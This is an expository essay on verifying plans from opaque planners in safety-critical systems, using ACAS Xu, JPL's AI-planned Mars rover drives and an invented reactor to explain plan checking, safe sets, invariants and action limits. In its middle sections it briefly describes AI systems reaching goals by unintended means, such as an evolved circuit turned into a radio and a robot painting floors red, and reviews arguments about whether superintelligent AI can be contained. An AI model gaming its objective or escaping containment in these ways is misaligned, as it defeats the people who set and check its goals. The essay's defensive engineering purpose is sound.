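# Verifying plans from opaque optimisers in safety-critical systems

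## What has to be verified: the planner, the plan or its execution

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs, called planners, that work out what to do in advance. A planner takes a description of the present situation and a goal, and returns actions that should lead from one to the other. According to Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's textbook on acting, planning and learning, this requires a model that predicts what each action would bring about and a search over the alternatives. Engineers use planners because they can search far more alternatives than people can, but the size of the search also means that people often cannot follow it. A planner is opaque if nobody can usefully follow its search or computation.

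The textbook chapter *Discrete planning* gives the usual notation. The world is in a state *x*. The planner picks an action *u* from *U(x)*, the actions available in that state, and a transition function gives the next state, *x′ = f(x, u)*. The planner must find a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) uses a toy example in which two blocks lie on a table and the goal is to have block *a* on block *b*. The plan is to pick up *a* and put it down on *b*. Anyone can check this plan by hand. The robot's hand starts empty, so it can pick up *a*, and nothing covers *b*, so *a* can go there.

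In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had one of Anthropic's Claude models plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The model used orbital images and slope data to set waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts new instructions. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

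ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the geometry of an encounter with another aircraft to issue one of five advisories for horizontal conflicts: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The process-plant example is an invented reactor. Every ten minutes, an optimiser compares many schedules of feed and cooling for the rest of the shift and sends the first part of the cheapest one to the valves.

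### Why nobody can follow the search

Sometimes the search is too large for anyone to follow, even though an engineer can look up any of its results. This is true of ACAS Xu, whose designers computed offline the expected cost of each advisory in each situation and stored the results in tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) lists the grid: 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, 12 for each aircraft's speed, 41 for distance and 39 for each of two angles. That makes 89,799,840 states. There are five such tables, one for each previous advisory, so they hold about 449 million entries.

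In other systems, including some versions of ACAS Xu, training produced the decision rule. ACAS Xu's tables do not fit on aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the horizontal table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after a roughly 180-fold reduction, while the latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Ghallab and colleagues call a learned function that goes straight from situation to action a "black box" that is difficult to explain, verify or validate. They prefer learning explicit models, which an engineer can at least analyse.

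The supplier may also keep the method secret. *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes deliberate secrecy from the opacity that comes with machine learning and its scale. It also lists technical illiteracy, which a verifier can overcome by hiring someone with the right skills. A contract can require the supplier to disclose its method, but disclosure doesn't make 449 million table entries or a trained network easy to follow. A system can be opaque for more than one reason, so a plant that gets access to its vendor's code may find a neural network inside.

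### Planner, plan and execution

An engineer can verify the planner before anyone deploys it, the finished plan before anyone carries it out, or the execution while it runs.

Verifying the planner is the most ambitious of these jobs, because the claim covers every plan the program will ever produce. Hill and colleagues point out that even well-understood planning algorithms have produced incorrect plans, and that as of 2020 nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner. On learned planners, Christensen and colleagues recount that Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

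Often only testing remains, and test scores need careful reading. Boniol and colleagues took five of the 45 networks in a widely used neural version of ACAS Xu and compared them with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where it called for a manoeuvre. An overall average would have hidden this gap, because "clear of conflict" fills a large part of the table. A mismatch need not mean a collision, since weak left in place of strong left counts the same as right in place of left. Even a perfect score would cover only the planner. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, since information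 can get lost at each step from sensor to model to physical action.

Verifying a finished plan supports a much smaller claim, about that plan only, but it is much easier than verifying the planner. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) say this in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, and their planner, MrSPOCK, shows why. It drafts long-term plans for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter, combining a general planning engine with a greedy construction procedure and a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate plans by repeated variation and selection. That combination would be hard to audit, but its output is a timeline of science, maintenance and communication periods, which a separate program can check without access to the search. The planner can therefore stay secret, provided that the supplier hands over the plan in a readable form.

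For the Mars rover drives, JPL verified the plan. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes Claude's output as commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that predates the model by many years. JPL's engineers ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. This check provides good evidence about the commands and software, but weaker evidence about the terrain.

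A valid plan can still fail during execution, as Cesta and colleagues note, because of disturbances that nobody could model in advance. JPL's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines, and its animation shows path options that the rover's software was evaluating on the way, so the plan that was run through the twin had not specified every movement.

Sometimes there is little time to check a plan before the system acts on it. Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that an emergency landing system took control of a King Air after a pressurisation problem at 23,000 feet, selected an airport and landed, while the two pilots, still conscious, monitored it. Software can also monitor execution. Brat and Pai's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses "runtime monitoring" to mean observing a running system and "runtime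 assurance" to mean monitoring it and responding, for example by switching to a simpler backup controller.

### Why a policy offers no plan to inspect

ACAS Xu is a policy, a rule that picks the next action from the current situation, so it never produces a list of future manoeuvres. LaValle (2020), in *Defining a plan*, writes such a rule as a function *π* that assigns to every state *x* an action *π(x)* from *U(x)*. (He calls it a feedback plan, but "policy" is used here to distinguish it from a plan that someone can read through.) The next state, *x′ = f(x, π(x), θ)*, also depends on *θ*, which stands for outside influences such as the wind, a sticking valve or the other aircraft's turn. Anyone who has *π* can tell which action will follow in any given state, but nobody can tell beforehand which states will arise. LaValle notes in *A Plan and Its Execution* (2020) that repeated runs from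 the same initial state therefore lead to different future states.

Suppose the other aircraft can do one of five things each second. Over ten seconds that gives 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, possible sequences, each with its own string of advisories, so there is no single plan to check. The verifier can either try to prove something about the policy across all its states, which is verifying the planner, or check each action as it comes, which is verifying the execution. This is a drawback with a learned policy, because verifying a plan would have taken the least effort of the three.

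A plan with a few written-out conditions is still a plan rather than a policy, because a person can read a condition such as "If the pump trips, close valve 3" before the shift begins.

Many systems fall in between. The reactor's optimiser plans some way ahead, carries out the first few actions, observes the result and plans again. A checker can read each fragment if there is time before the valves move. But Ghallab and colleagues warn that this scheme can lead to situations from which the goal is out of reach. It can also bring the plant to a state from which it can't be kept safe, even if every fragment passed its check.

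### Seven terms

The reactor can supply the examples. Its numbers are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result that engineers built the planner to achieve | 40 tonnes of product by the end of the shift |
| Safety constraint | A condition that must hold throughout execution, whether or not the planner reaches its goal | Pressure stays below 12 bar at every moment |
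| Action set | The actions that the planner is physically able to cause, at a given moment and in a given state | Any opening of the feed valve up to a mechanical stop at 60% |
| Safe set | The states from which some available continuation keeps to the safety constraint | 11 bar and rising, with enough cooling in hand to level off at 11.8 |
| Plan checker | A program, separate from the planner, that accepts or rejects a plan against a stated model and stated constraints | A simulation that steps through the schedule and rejects it if the pressure touches 12 bar |
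| Model gap | A difference between the model behind the check and the real plant, vehicle or terrain | The model has a clean cooling coil; scale has cost the real coil a fifth of its capacity |
| False pass | A check that accepts an unsafe action or plan | The simulated pressure peaks at 11.6 bar, the checker accepts, and the real reactor reaches 12.3 |

The action set contains everything the optimiser is physically able to do, whether or not anyone intended it. If the optimiser's account can write to the cooling pump's speed limit, changing that limit belongs to the action set, even if no schedule has ever changed it.

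Let *C* be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraint. The safe set *S* is the largest subset of *C* in which every state *x* has at least one action *u* that keeps the next state, *f(x, u)*, in *S*. If the model includes disturbances, the same action must keep the next state in *S* for every disturbance *θ* that the model allows.

A state can therefore satisfy the constraint and still lie outside the safe set. Suppose the pressure is rising by 0.4 bar a minute, and full cooling takes four minutes to bring that rate evenly down to zero. Even if full cooling starts immediately, the pressure will climb another 0.8 bar. From 11 bar it peaks at 11.8, but from 11.4 it peaks at 12.2, so a reactor at 11.4 bar is still within the 12-bar limit but can no longer avoid exceeding it. A monitor that waits for 12 bar would act too late. Brat and Pai touch on the same problem when they recommend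 that engineers verify that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it.

### Verification and validation

Verification establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation establishes that those requirements, and the model behind them, are the right ones. Cesta and colleagues use the old engineering phrases for these, "building the system right" and "building the right system".

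On the Mars Express orbiter, for example, maintenance periods must come at least two and at most five orbits apart. In MrSPOCK, that rule was missing from the domain model, the formal description of what the spacecraft can do and when, and the specialised solver enforced it separately. A checker that took its requirements from the domain model alone would accept a plan with six orbits between maintenance periods. That result would be correct as verification against the model, and someone would find the error only by comparing the model with what the mission's operators need. Cesta and colleagues describe the general problem of plans that are correct with respect to the model but of no use in the real world.

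Christensen and colleagues pair a neural network with a small table of the network's known errors and guarantee 100% correct outputs. "Correct" here means that the outputs match the original collision-avoidance table at its grid points. The guarantee does not cover whether that table's advisories keep real aircraft apart, which needs separate validation. Formal methods have a similar limit. A model checker, which explores every reachable state of a model, can prove that no plan in the model breaks a given property, but a person still has to supply the property and vouch for the model.

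Someone who has to verify an opaque planner, or to judge whether others have done so, faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. What to predict: which claims about the result can hold without knowledge of the steps.
2. What to forbid: which actions to remove from the action set, so that no search can select them.
3. What to check in advance: whether a finished plan exists, and against which model and constraints to check it.
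4. What to test: how to sample the planner's behaviour where nobody can check its plans one by one.
5. What to monitor: which signals show, while there is still a way out, that execution is leaving the safe set.
6. What to show a regulator or safety assessor: which evidence supports which claim, and under what assumptions.

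## Deciding what can be predicted without predicting the steps

An engineer who cannot follow a planner's search can still predict some things about the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend is driving her to the airport. She can't predict which way he will go at each junction, but she can predict that they will reach the airport. She would predict the same if he lived in another district and took different streets, because she knows that he wants her to catch her flight, knows the city and can plan a route.

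IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, although its programmers could not have predicted its next move. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. People who write a program that plays better than they do therefore cannot predict its moves without a machine's help. The principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how an observer becomes less sure of a program's actions, but surer of where they will lead, as the program gets stronger.

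The qualification "without a machine's help" matters to an engineer. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted a move by running a second copy of Deep Blue. A plant can do the same with its optimiser if the same input always gives the same output. Its staff can then read the plan before the valves move, but they still need a way to judge what the plan would lead to.

Arbital separates knowledge of the moves from knowledge of the outcome with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move to which she gave only 2%, she should conclude that her prospects have probably got worse, because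 Deep Blue rated that move above the ones she thought better. If RandomBlue plays it, she should conclude that it is probably a bad move picked by chance.

When the reactor's optimiser produces a strange schedule, an operator can draw conclusions only about its cost. The schedule is probably cheaper than anything she had in mind, unless an error in the model makes it look cheap. She can't conclude that the pressure will stay below 12 bar.

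### The argument and its premises

The forecast needs three premises:

1. **Goal.** The planner chooses its actions to bring about a known result.
2. **Competence.** It is good at finding such actions in situations of a certain kind.
3. **Domain.** The present situation is of that kind.

It follows that the result will probably come about, and none of the premises mentions a particular action. The argument also applies to systems with little intelligence. We can predict that a thermostat set to 20 °C will keep a room at about that temperature, even though we can't predict when it will switch the heating on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. If the night is too cold for the heater to keep up, the domain premise is false and the prediction fails.

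The goal premise can be hard to establish. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether anyone could predict the behaviour of highly intelligent AI, suspect that it begs the question. If a system's "goal" is only a summary of what the system tends to do, then claiming to know the goal is already claiming to predict the behaviour. A goal picked up in training may also differ from the one the trainers intended. In their example, a robot learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers may think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but it has learned to prefer red ground, and it starts painting the floor once it has access to red paint.

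They accept that engineers would solve the problem by writing the goal into the system, but they call this a technological fantasy for the systems they have in mind. It is ordinary practice in a process plant, where the reactor's optimiser minimises a cost function that an engineer can read. The designers of ACAS Xu also computed its tables from explicit costs. The objection is therefore weak against a solver with a written objective, but much stronger against a learned policy or a language model, where most of the evidence about the goal comes from past behaviour.

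### A forecast from chess ratings

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a weak player watches Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. To predict either man's next move, the weak player can only pick the best move he can see, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win.

Chess ratings put a number on that belief. In the Elo system, a player's rating rises and falls with results against other rated players. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

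E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the player with the 400-point lead should collect about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

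The forecast uses only *d*, the difference between the two players' ratings. It doesn't use positions or moves, so it works equally well for a player whose thinking nobody can follow. But ratings come from past results, so the forecast assumes that both players are about as strong as they were when they earned their ratings and are still playing the same game. A program with a high rating in ordinary chess has no rating for chess on a larger board until it has played that game.

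A planner's track record has the same limits, and a software update can make it obsolete because the new version is in effect a different planner. Even a good record may be too weak for safety purposes. A reactor with three shifts a day runs 1,095 shifts a year. If its optimiser reaches the production goal in 99% of them, it misses about eleven times a year. That failure rate might be acceptable for production goals, but not for overpressures.

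The Elo forecast also covers only the result of the game. A player who sacrifices her queen to force checkmate scores 1, the same as a player who wins without losing a piece, so the ratings can't predict whether the queen will survive.

### Reaching the goal by unexpected means

Safety engineers usually care about how a plan achieves its goal, not only whether it does. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly varying signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Someone who had predicted an oscillating signal would have been right, but the experimenters presumably also wanted a circuit that would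 work without computers nearby, which the task did not require. Soares and Fallenstein add that the algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the much broader claim that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. The paper doesn't support this with a count, and a planner doesn't pick its path at random from all possible ones. But even if unsafe paths are in the minority, a planner whose objective doesn't distinguish them from safe ones will take an unsafe path whenever it finds one that scores better.

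A more thorough search can make this worse. Suppose a thousand schedules would each produce the reactor's 40 tonnes, but the ten cheapest use too little cooling and let the pressure exceed 12 bar. The optimiser's objective includes cost but no pressure limit. If it compares 20 randomly chosen schedules and keeps the cheapest, it has about an 18% chance of choosing one of the dangerous ten. Comparing more schedules tends to lower the cost of the one it chooses, but raises that chance to about 89% with 200 schedules and 100% with all thousand.

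Engineers should fix this by writing the pressure limit into the optimiser. Respecting the limit then becomes part of the task, so the competence argument applies to it, as far as the track record and the optimiser's model of the pressure can be trusted. The argument still doesn't apply to constraints that nobody wrote down.

Knowing that an optimiser is competent lets us predict some of the means it will use. In Arbital's example of a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables, an observer could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. In the reactor, if cooling costs money, the cheapest permitted schedule will probably run close to the pressure limit. An engineer can therefore expect a good optimiser to use up most of any margin it is allowed, and a model error of a few tenths of a bar may be enough for the real pressure to exceed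 the limit.

### Properties that hold whatever the planner chooses

A bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares until it is captured, because bishops move diagonally and all the squares on a diagonal have the same colour. This is true whether the player is Deep Blue, RandomBlue or a beginner, so we can predict it without knowing how skilled the player is. A property like this is called an invariant, which means that it holds at the start and every available action preserves it.

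In the notation introduced earlier, let *I* be the set of states that have the property. The initial state must lie in *I*. For every state *x* in *I*, every action *u* in *U(x)* and every disturbance *θ* the model allows, the next state *f(x, u)* must also lie in *I*. By induction, the property then holds for as long as the system runs. The proof does not depend on how the planner picks *u*, so it needs no assumption about the planner's competence or motive.

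Many invariants come from physical limits. The reactor's feed valve has a mechanical stop at 60%, so no command can open it further while the stop is intact. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument about chemistry, that even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

Software can impose invariants too. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe a model that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat. The model might return 1.7, which is not a valid probability. A clip function placed after the model turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below 0 into 0, so the final output always lies between 0 and 1. They generalise this to a "judge", a function that approves or rejects each output. If it rejects one, the system returns a substitute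 that the judge approves. Every final output therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the model computed. The filter takes extra computing time and may make the system less accurate, and Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge.

An agent can break the guarantee because the judge examines one output at a time, whereas the agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop. A property that holds for each output may not hold for the whole run. Each feed command to the reactor may respect the 60% stop while the sequence of commands drives the pressure past 12 bar. An invariant about pressure has to restrict the actions in each state so that the reactor remains in its safe set.

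Invariants are often useless for predicting success. A bishop that stays on light squares may be on the losing side, and a feed valve that never opens stays within its stop but produces nothing. The proof of an invariant also depends on a complete list of actions. If Bird and Layzell had listed the actions available to their circuit board, they probably would not have included receiving radio signals. A comparable oversight in the plant would be to forget that the optimiser's account can change the cooling pump's speed limit. However, an invariant still holds when the planner is replaced, as long as the new planner has the same actions, whereas a track record has to start again.

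### Whether smarter planners are harder to predict

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. Someone who could predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, but by definition no person is. This is essentially Vinge's Principle. The argument doesn't rule out predicting the system by running a second copy of it, since a person can do that without becoming any smarter. The principle also doesn't apply to very simple, closed domains, as Arbital concedes. For example, no machine can outplay a person who has mastered noughts and crosses.

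Yampolskiy largely agrees with Yudkowsky about outcomes, quoting his remark about a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". He notes that the developers of Deep Blue and of the Go program AlphaZero could predict only that their systems would try to win, and the systems did win. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that a process whose details nobody can predict without running it step by step can still be predictable when described more coarsely.

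Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow from his proof, because an unpredictable choice among harmless actions is still harmless. His conclusion becomes plausible if people cannot list the system's dangerous actions, which may well be true of a general AI acting in the open world. It is much less plausible for an optimiser that can only move two valves.

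Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a different argument that prediction gets harder as intelligence grows. They take deliberation, the weighing of reasons before a decision, to be essential to intelligence, and argue that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before going through it. If a fairly simple algorithm could predict whether a system will behave safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that algorithm on itself and learn in advance how its deliberations about safety would end. Since this is impossible, they conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

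Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts. People often predict their own decisions with fair confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want any probabilistic method to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no such method for systems likely to have general intelligence. That requirement is reasonable when the stakes are high, and a track record can't prove a margin of error for conditions it doesn't cover.

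The self-prediction argument fails against invariants, even in its strict form. A chess player who is still thinking doesn't know which move she will make, but she is certain that her light-squared bishop, if it moves, will land on a light square. Knowing this doesn't end her deliberation, because it is true of every move she is considering. The argument concerns deliberations that change the probability of an unsafe outcome, and no deliberation can change that probability if no available action leads to such an outcome.

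Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also appeal to the good regulator theorem, according to which anything that controls a system must contain a model of that system. They infer that a device that controls an AI must be about as complex as the AI, and might be just as hard to predict. But a device that protects the reactor has to control the reactor, and a usable model of the reactor can be far simpler than the optimiser.

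### What the undecidability results rule out

The broadest objection comes from computability theory. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts, which makes the question "undecidable". Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

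*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose an algorithm, *Harm(R, D)*, could always decide correctly whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if *T* halts on *I*. Applying *Harm* to it would therefore reveal whether *T* halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program and input. So *Harm* cannot exist. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program, and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world.

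The proof rules out only an algorithm that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which anyone can predict. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and that engineers have used it in train scheduling. They think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the hardest problems. They may be right, but scheduling a reactor is more like scheduling trains than like solving those problems.

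CSER also suggests that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This may be difficult for the most flexible systems. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a finding that language models with external memory can simulate any Turing machine, and they put the burden of proof on developers who claim to have built a highly intelligent system without this ability. Plant operators who let a language model write and run its own code should expect to meet that burden.

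Even for arbitrary machines, undecidability is disputed. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) formalises traits such as being contained or being moral, and concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a given trait. An engineer with a finished plan doesn't have to take sides.

For example, the reactor's schedule for an eight-hour shift in ten-minute steps has 48 actions. Starting from the present state, a checker applies *f* for each action in turn and tests the safety constraint after each one, so it finishes in 48 steps. If the schedule contains five yes-or-no conditions, they can turn out in at most 32 ways, so the check takes at most 32 × 48 = 1,536 steps. The checker never runs the optimiser or reads its code, so the check doesn't depend on whether any property of the optimiser is decidable. A detailed model may make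 each step slow, but the check still finishes.

The format of the plan matters. If a language model returns a script in a general programming language, with a loop that repeats until some condition is true, the script can contain Alfonseca and colleagues' construction, and the checker may face the halting problem after all. Engineers can prevent this by accepting only finite lists of actions or by limiting the repetitions of every loop. The search for a plan might also never end, so engineers can set a deadline. If no plan arrives by then, the plant responds as it would to a rejected plan.

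Designers can also restrict the planner itself. Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, but show that it becomes decidable for systems that always halt, such as a neural network with a fixed number of layers. If the network's input has *L* bits, someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable problem can still be intractable. Testing every 32-bit input takes about 4.3 billion runs, which a computer can do, but testing every 300-bit input takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

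In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that requiring systems to halt doesn't solve the problem. He grants that safety is decidable for one fixed finite structure, but the check may take hopelessly long. Chess, for example, is finite, but he puts the number of positions at about 10⁴⁴. Certifying safety across all possible finite hardware configurations is undecidable. He also argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modifying system will keep a safety property through its next modification. He summarises the results for fixed systems as a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe system) and tractable at once.

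This is a single-author preprint about general AI, but plan checkers face a similar choice on a smaller scale, and they can give up completeness. A fast checker might use a crude model that always overestimates the pressure, and reject any schedule that reaches 12 bar in that model. It would reject some safe schedules but accept no unsafe ones, as long as the model never underestimates the pressure.

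The result about self-modification also matters in practice, because a proof about version 4 of an optimiser doesn't carry over to version 5. A plant that relies on the proof should therefore keep version 4 until someone has verified version 5. If the plant relies on an invariant instead, it can install version 5 at once, provided the update gives the optimiser no new actions.

### Which claims each basis supports

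For the reactor, the two bases of prediction support the following claims.

| Claim | From the planner's competence | From an invariant |
|---|---|---|
| The shift will produce 40 tonnes | Yes, with the frequency in the track record, under similar conditions | No |
| The next command will set the feed valve to 35% | No | No |
| The feed valve will never open beyond 60% | Only if the limit is part of the planner's task, and then only with some probability | Yes, while the mechanical stop is intact |
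| The pressure will stay below 12 bar | Only if the limit is part of the planner's task, and then only with some probability | Yes, if every action left available keeps the reactor in its safe set and the model is right |
| There will be no harmful side effects that nobody thought of | No | Only those that the proven property happens to exclude |
| The claim will still hold after a software update | Only once the new version has its own record | Yes, if the action set stays the same |
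| The claim will still hold in unfamiliar conditions | No | Yes, if the model covers those conditions |

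## Limiting which actions the planner may choose

If no available action can break an invariant, it holds whatever the planner chooses. Engineers can therefore make an opaque planner more predictable by removing actions. For example, a strong chess program will play moves that a novice could never have imagined, but she knows it won't knock over the board because it can only choose chess moves.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain if we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. For a novice, a chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because it can only make chess moves.

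An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable than the people watching it. Yudkowsky points out that even a less competent program may surprise them if it searches options that people find hard to handle or uses facts they don't know. Someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house. An engineer who looks through strange schedules for signs of danger may be in the same position. If she limits the actuators instead, she has to know what they can do but doesn't have to recognise the strategy.

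### Drawing up the action set

Engineers start by listing the actuators, meaning everything in the plant that the planner's output can change. They should work from the wiring and account permissions rather than past schedules, which would miss the speed limit of the reactor's cooling pump. The optimiser does not need to change that setting, so the engineers should withdraw its permission.

Each remaining actuator needs a lowest and a highest value. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran the cooling plants of commercial buildings. At one site it controlled 12 settings. It could set the target temperature for each of three chillers, which cool the water, between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C). It had to run at least one cooling tower and at most three. It could set the flow of condenser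 water, which carries heat from the chillers to the towers, between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute.

Rates of change need limits too, since a jump between two harmless values can damage equipment. The controller could change a setting only in whole multiples of a fixed step, up to a maximum change. It also could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours. But a rate limit can be dangerous if it slows the return to safety, so the limit on the reactor's feed valve should apply only when the valve is opening.

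Some settings are dangerous only in combination. A wide-open feed valve may be safe with full cooling, and weak cooling may be safe with the feed almost shut, but a wide-open feed with weak cooling may be dangerous. Suppose both valves move in steps of 10 percentage points, the feed from 0 to 60% and the cooling from 0 to 100%, which gives 7 × 11 = 77 combinations. A rule that the cooling valve must be open at least as far as the feed valve leaves 56 of them. In the real building, Luo and colleagues counted about 10 million combinations even on a coarse grid, and their rules typically left about 100,000. This also made the search fast enough for the controller to make each decision within its one-minute limit.

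The limits must be enforced by something the planner can't change, such as a mechanical stop, a valve's own controller or the plant's control system. The planner should have a copy of them, so that it doesn't waste time on schedules the plant will reject, but safety should not depend on that copy. Engineers also have to decide in advance what the plant does when it rejects a command.

### Why a limit on each action is not enough

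Suppose a tank with a capacity of 100 m³ holds 80 m³ of water. Water flows out at 5 m³ an hour, and a planner may set the inflow anywhere between 0 and 10 m³ an hour. At maximum inflow the tank gains 5 m³ an hour, so it is full after four hours and then overflows, even though the planner has stayed within its limits. Reducing the maximum inflow to 5 m³ an hour would prevent the overflow, but the tank could then never refill, because the inflow could not exceed the outflow.

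A better rule makes the permitted inflow depend on the level. Let *x* be the level now and *u* the inflow for the next hour. The level an hour later is

x′ = x + u − 5

This must not exceed 100, so the planner may choose any *u* up to 105 − *x* or 10, whichever is smaller. It can use the full inflow up to a level of 95 m³. At 98 m³ it may use at most 7 m³ an hour, and at 100 m³ at most 5. These limits still let the planner fill the tank but prevent it from causing an overflow.

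The engineers have to restrict the planner more when they know less about the tank. The rule relies on the outflow, so if a blockage could stop the outflow completely, the limit becomes 100 − *x*, and the permitted inflow at 95 m³ drops from 10 to 5. If the level gauge may also read up to 2 m³ too low, the permitted inflow at a reading of 95 m³ drops to 3.

### Computing the safe set backwards

In this tank every level up to 100 m³ is safe, because the planner can shut off the inflow at once. Most equipment responds more slowly. Suppose the outflow is again a steady 5 m³ an hour, but the inflow takes whole-number values and can change by at most 2 m³ an hour from one hour to the next. If the tank is at 98 m³ and the last inflow was 10, the next inflow can't be lower than 8, so the tank overflows. The state now has to include the last inflow as well as the level.

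Engineers can find the safe set, the states from which a safe continuation exists, by working backwards:

1. Start with *S₀*, all the states that satisfy the safety constraint.
2. Remove every state in which no available action is sure to keep the next state inside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

In symbols, *Sₖ₊₁* contains each state *x* in *Sₖ* for which some action *u* in *U(x)* keeps *f(x, u, θ)* in *Sₖ* for every disturbance *θ*. For the tank, the highest remaining level in each round is as follows.

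| Inflow in the last hour (m³/h) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 96 |
| 9 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 8 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 7 or less | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The top row needs two rounds. From 97 m³ with a last inflow of 10, the planner can cut the inflow to 8 and reach exactly 100 m³, which the constraint allows. But round 1 removed the state with 100 m³ and an inflow of 8, because the next hour's inflow would be at least 6 and the tank would overflow. Round 2 therefore removes the state with 97 m³ as well.

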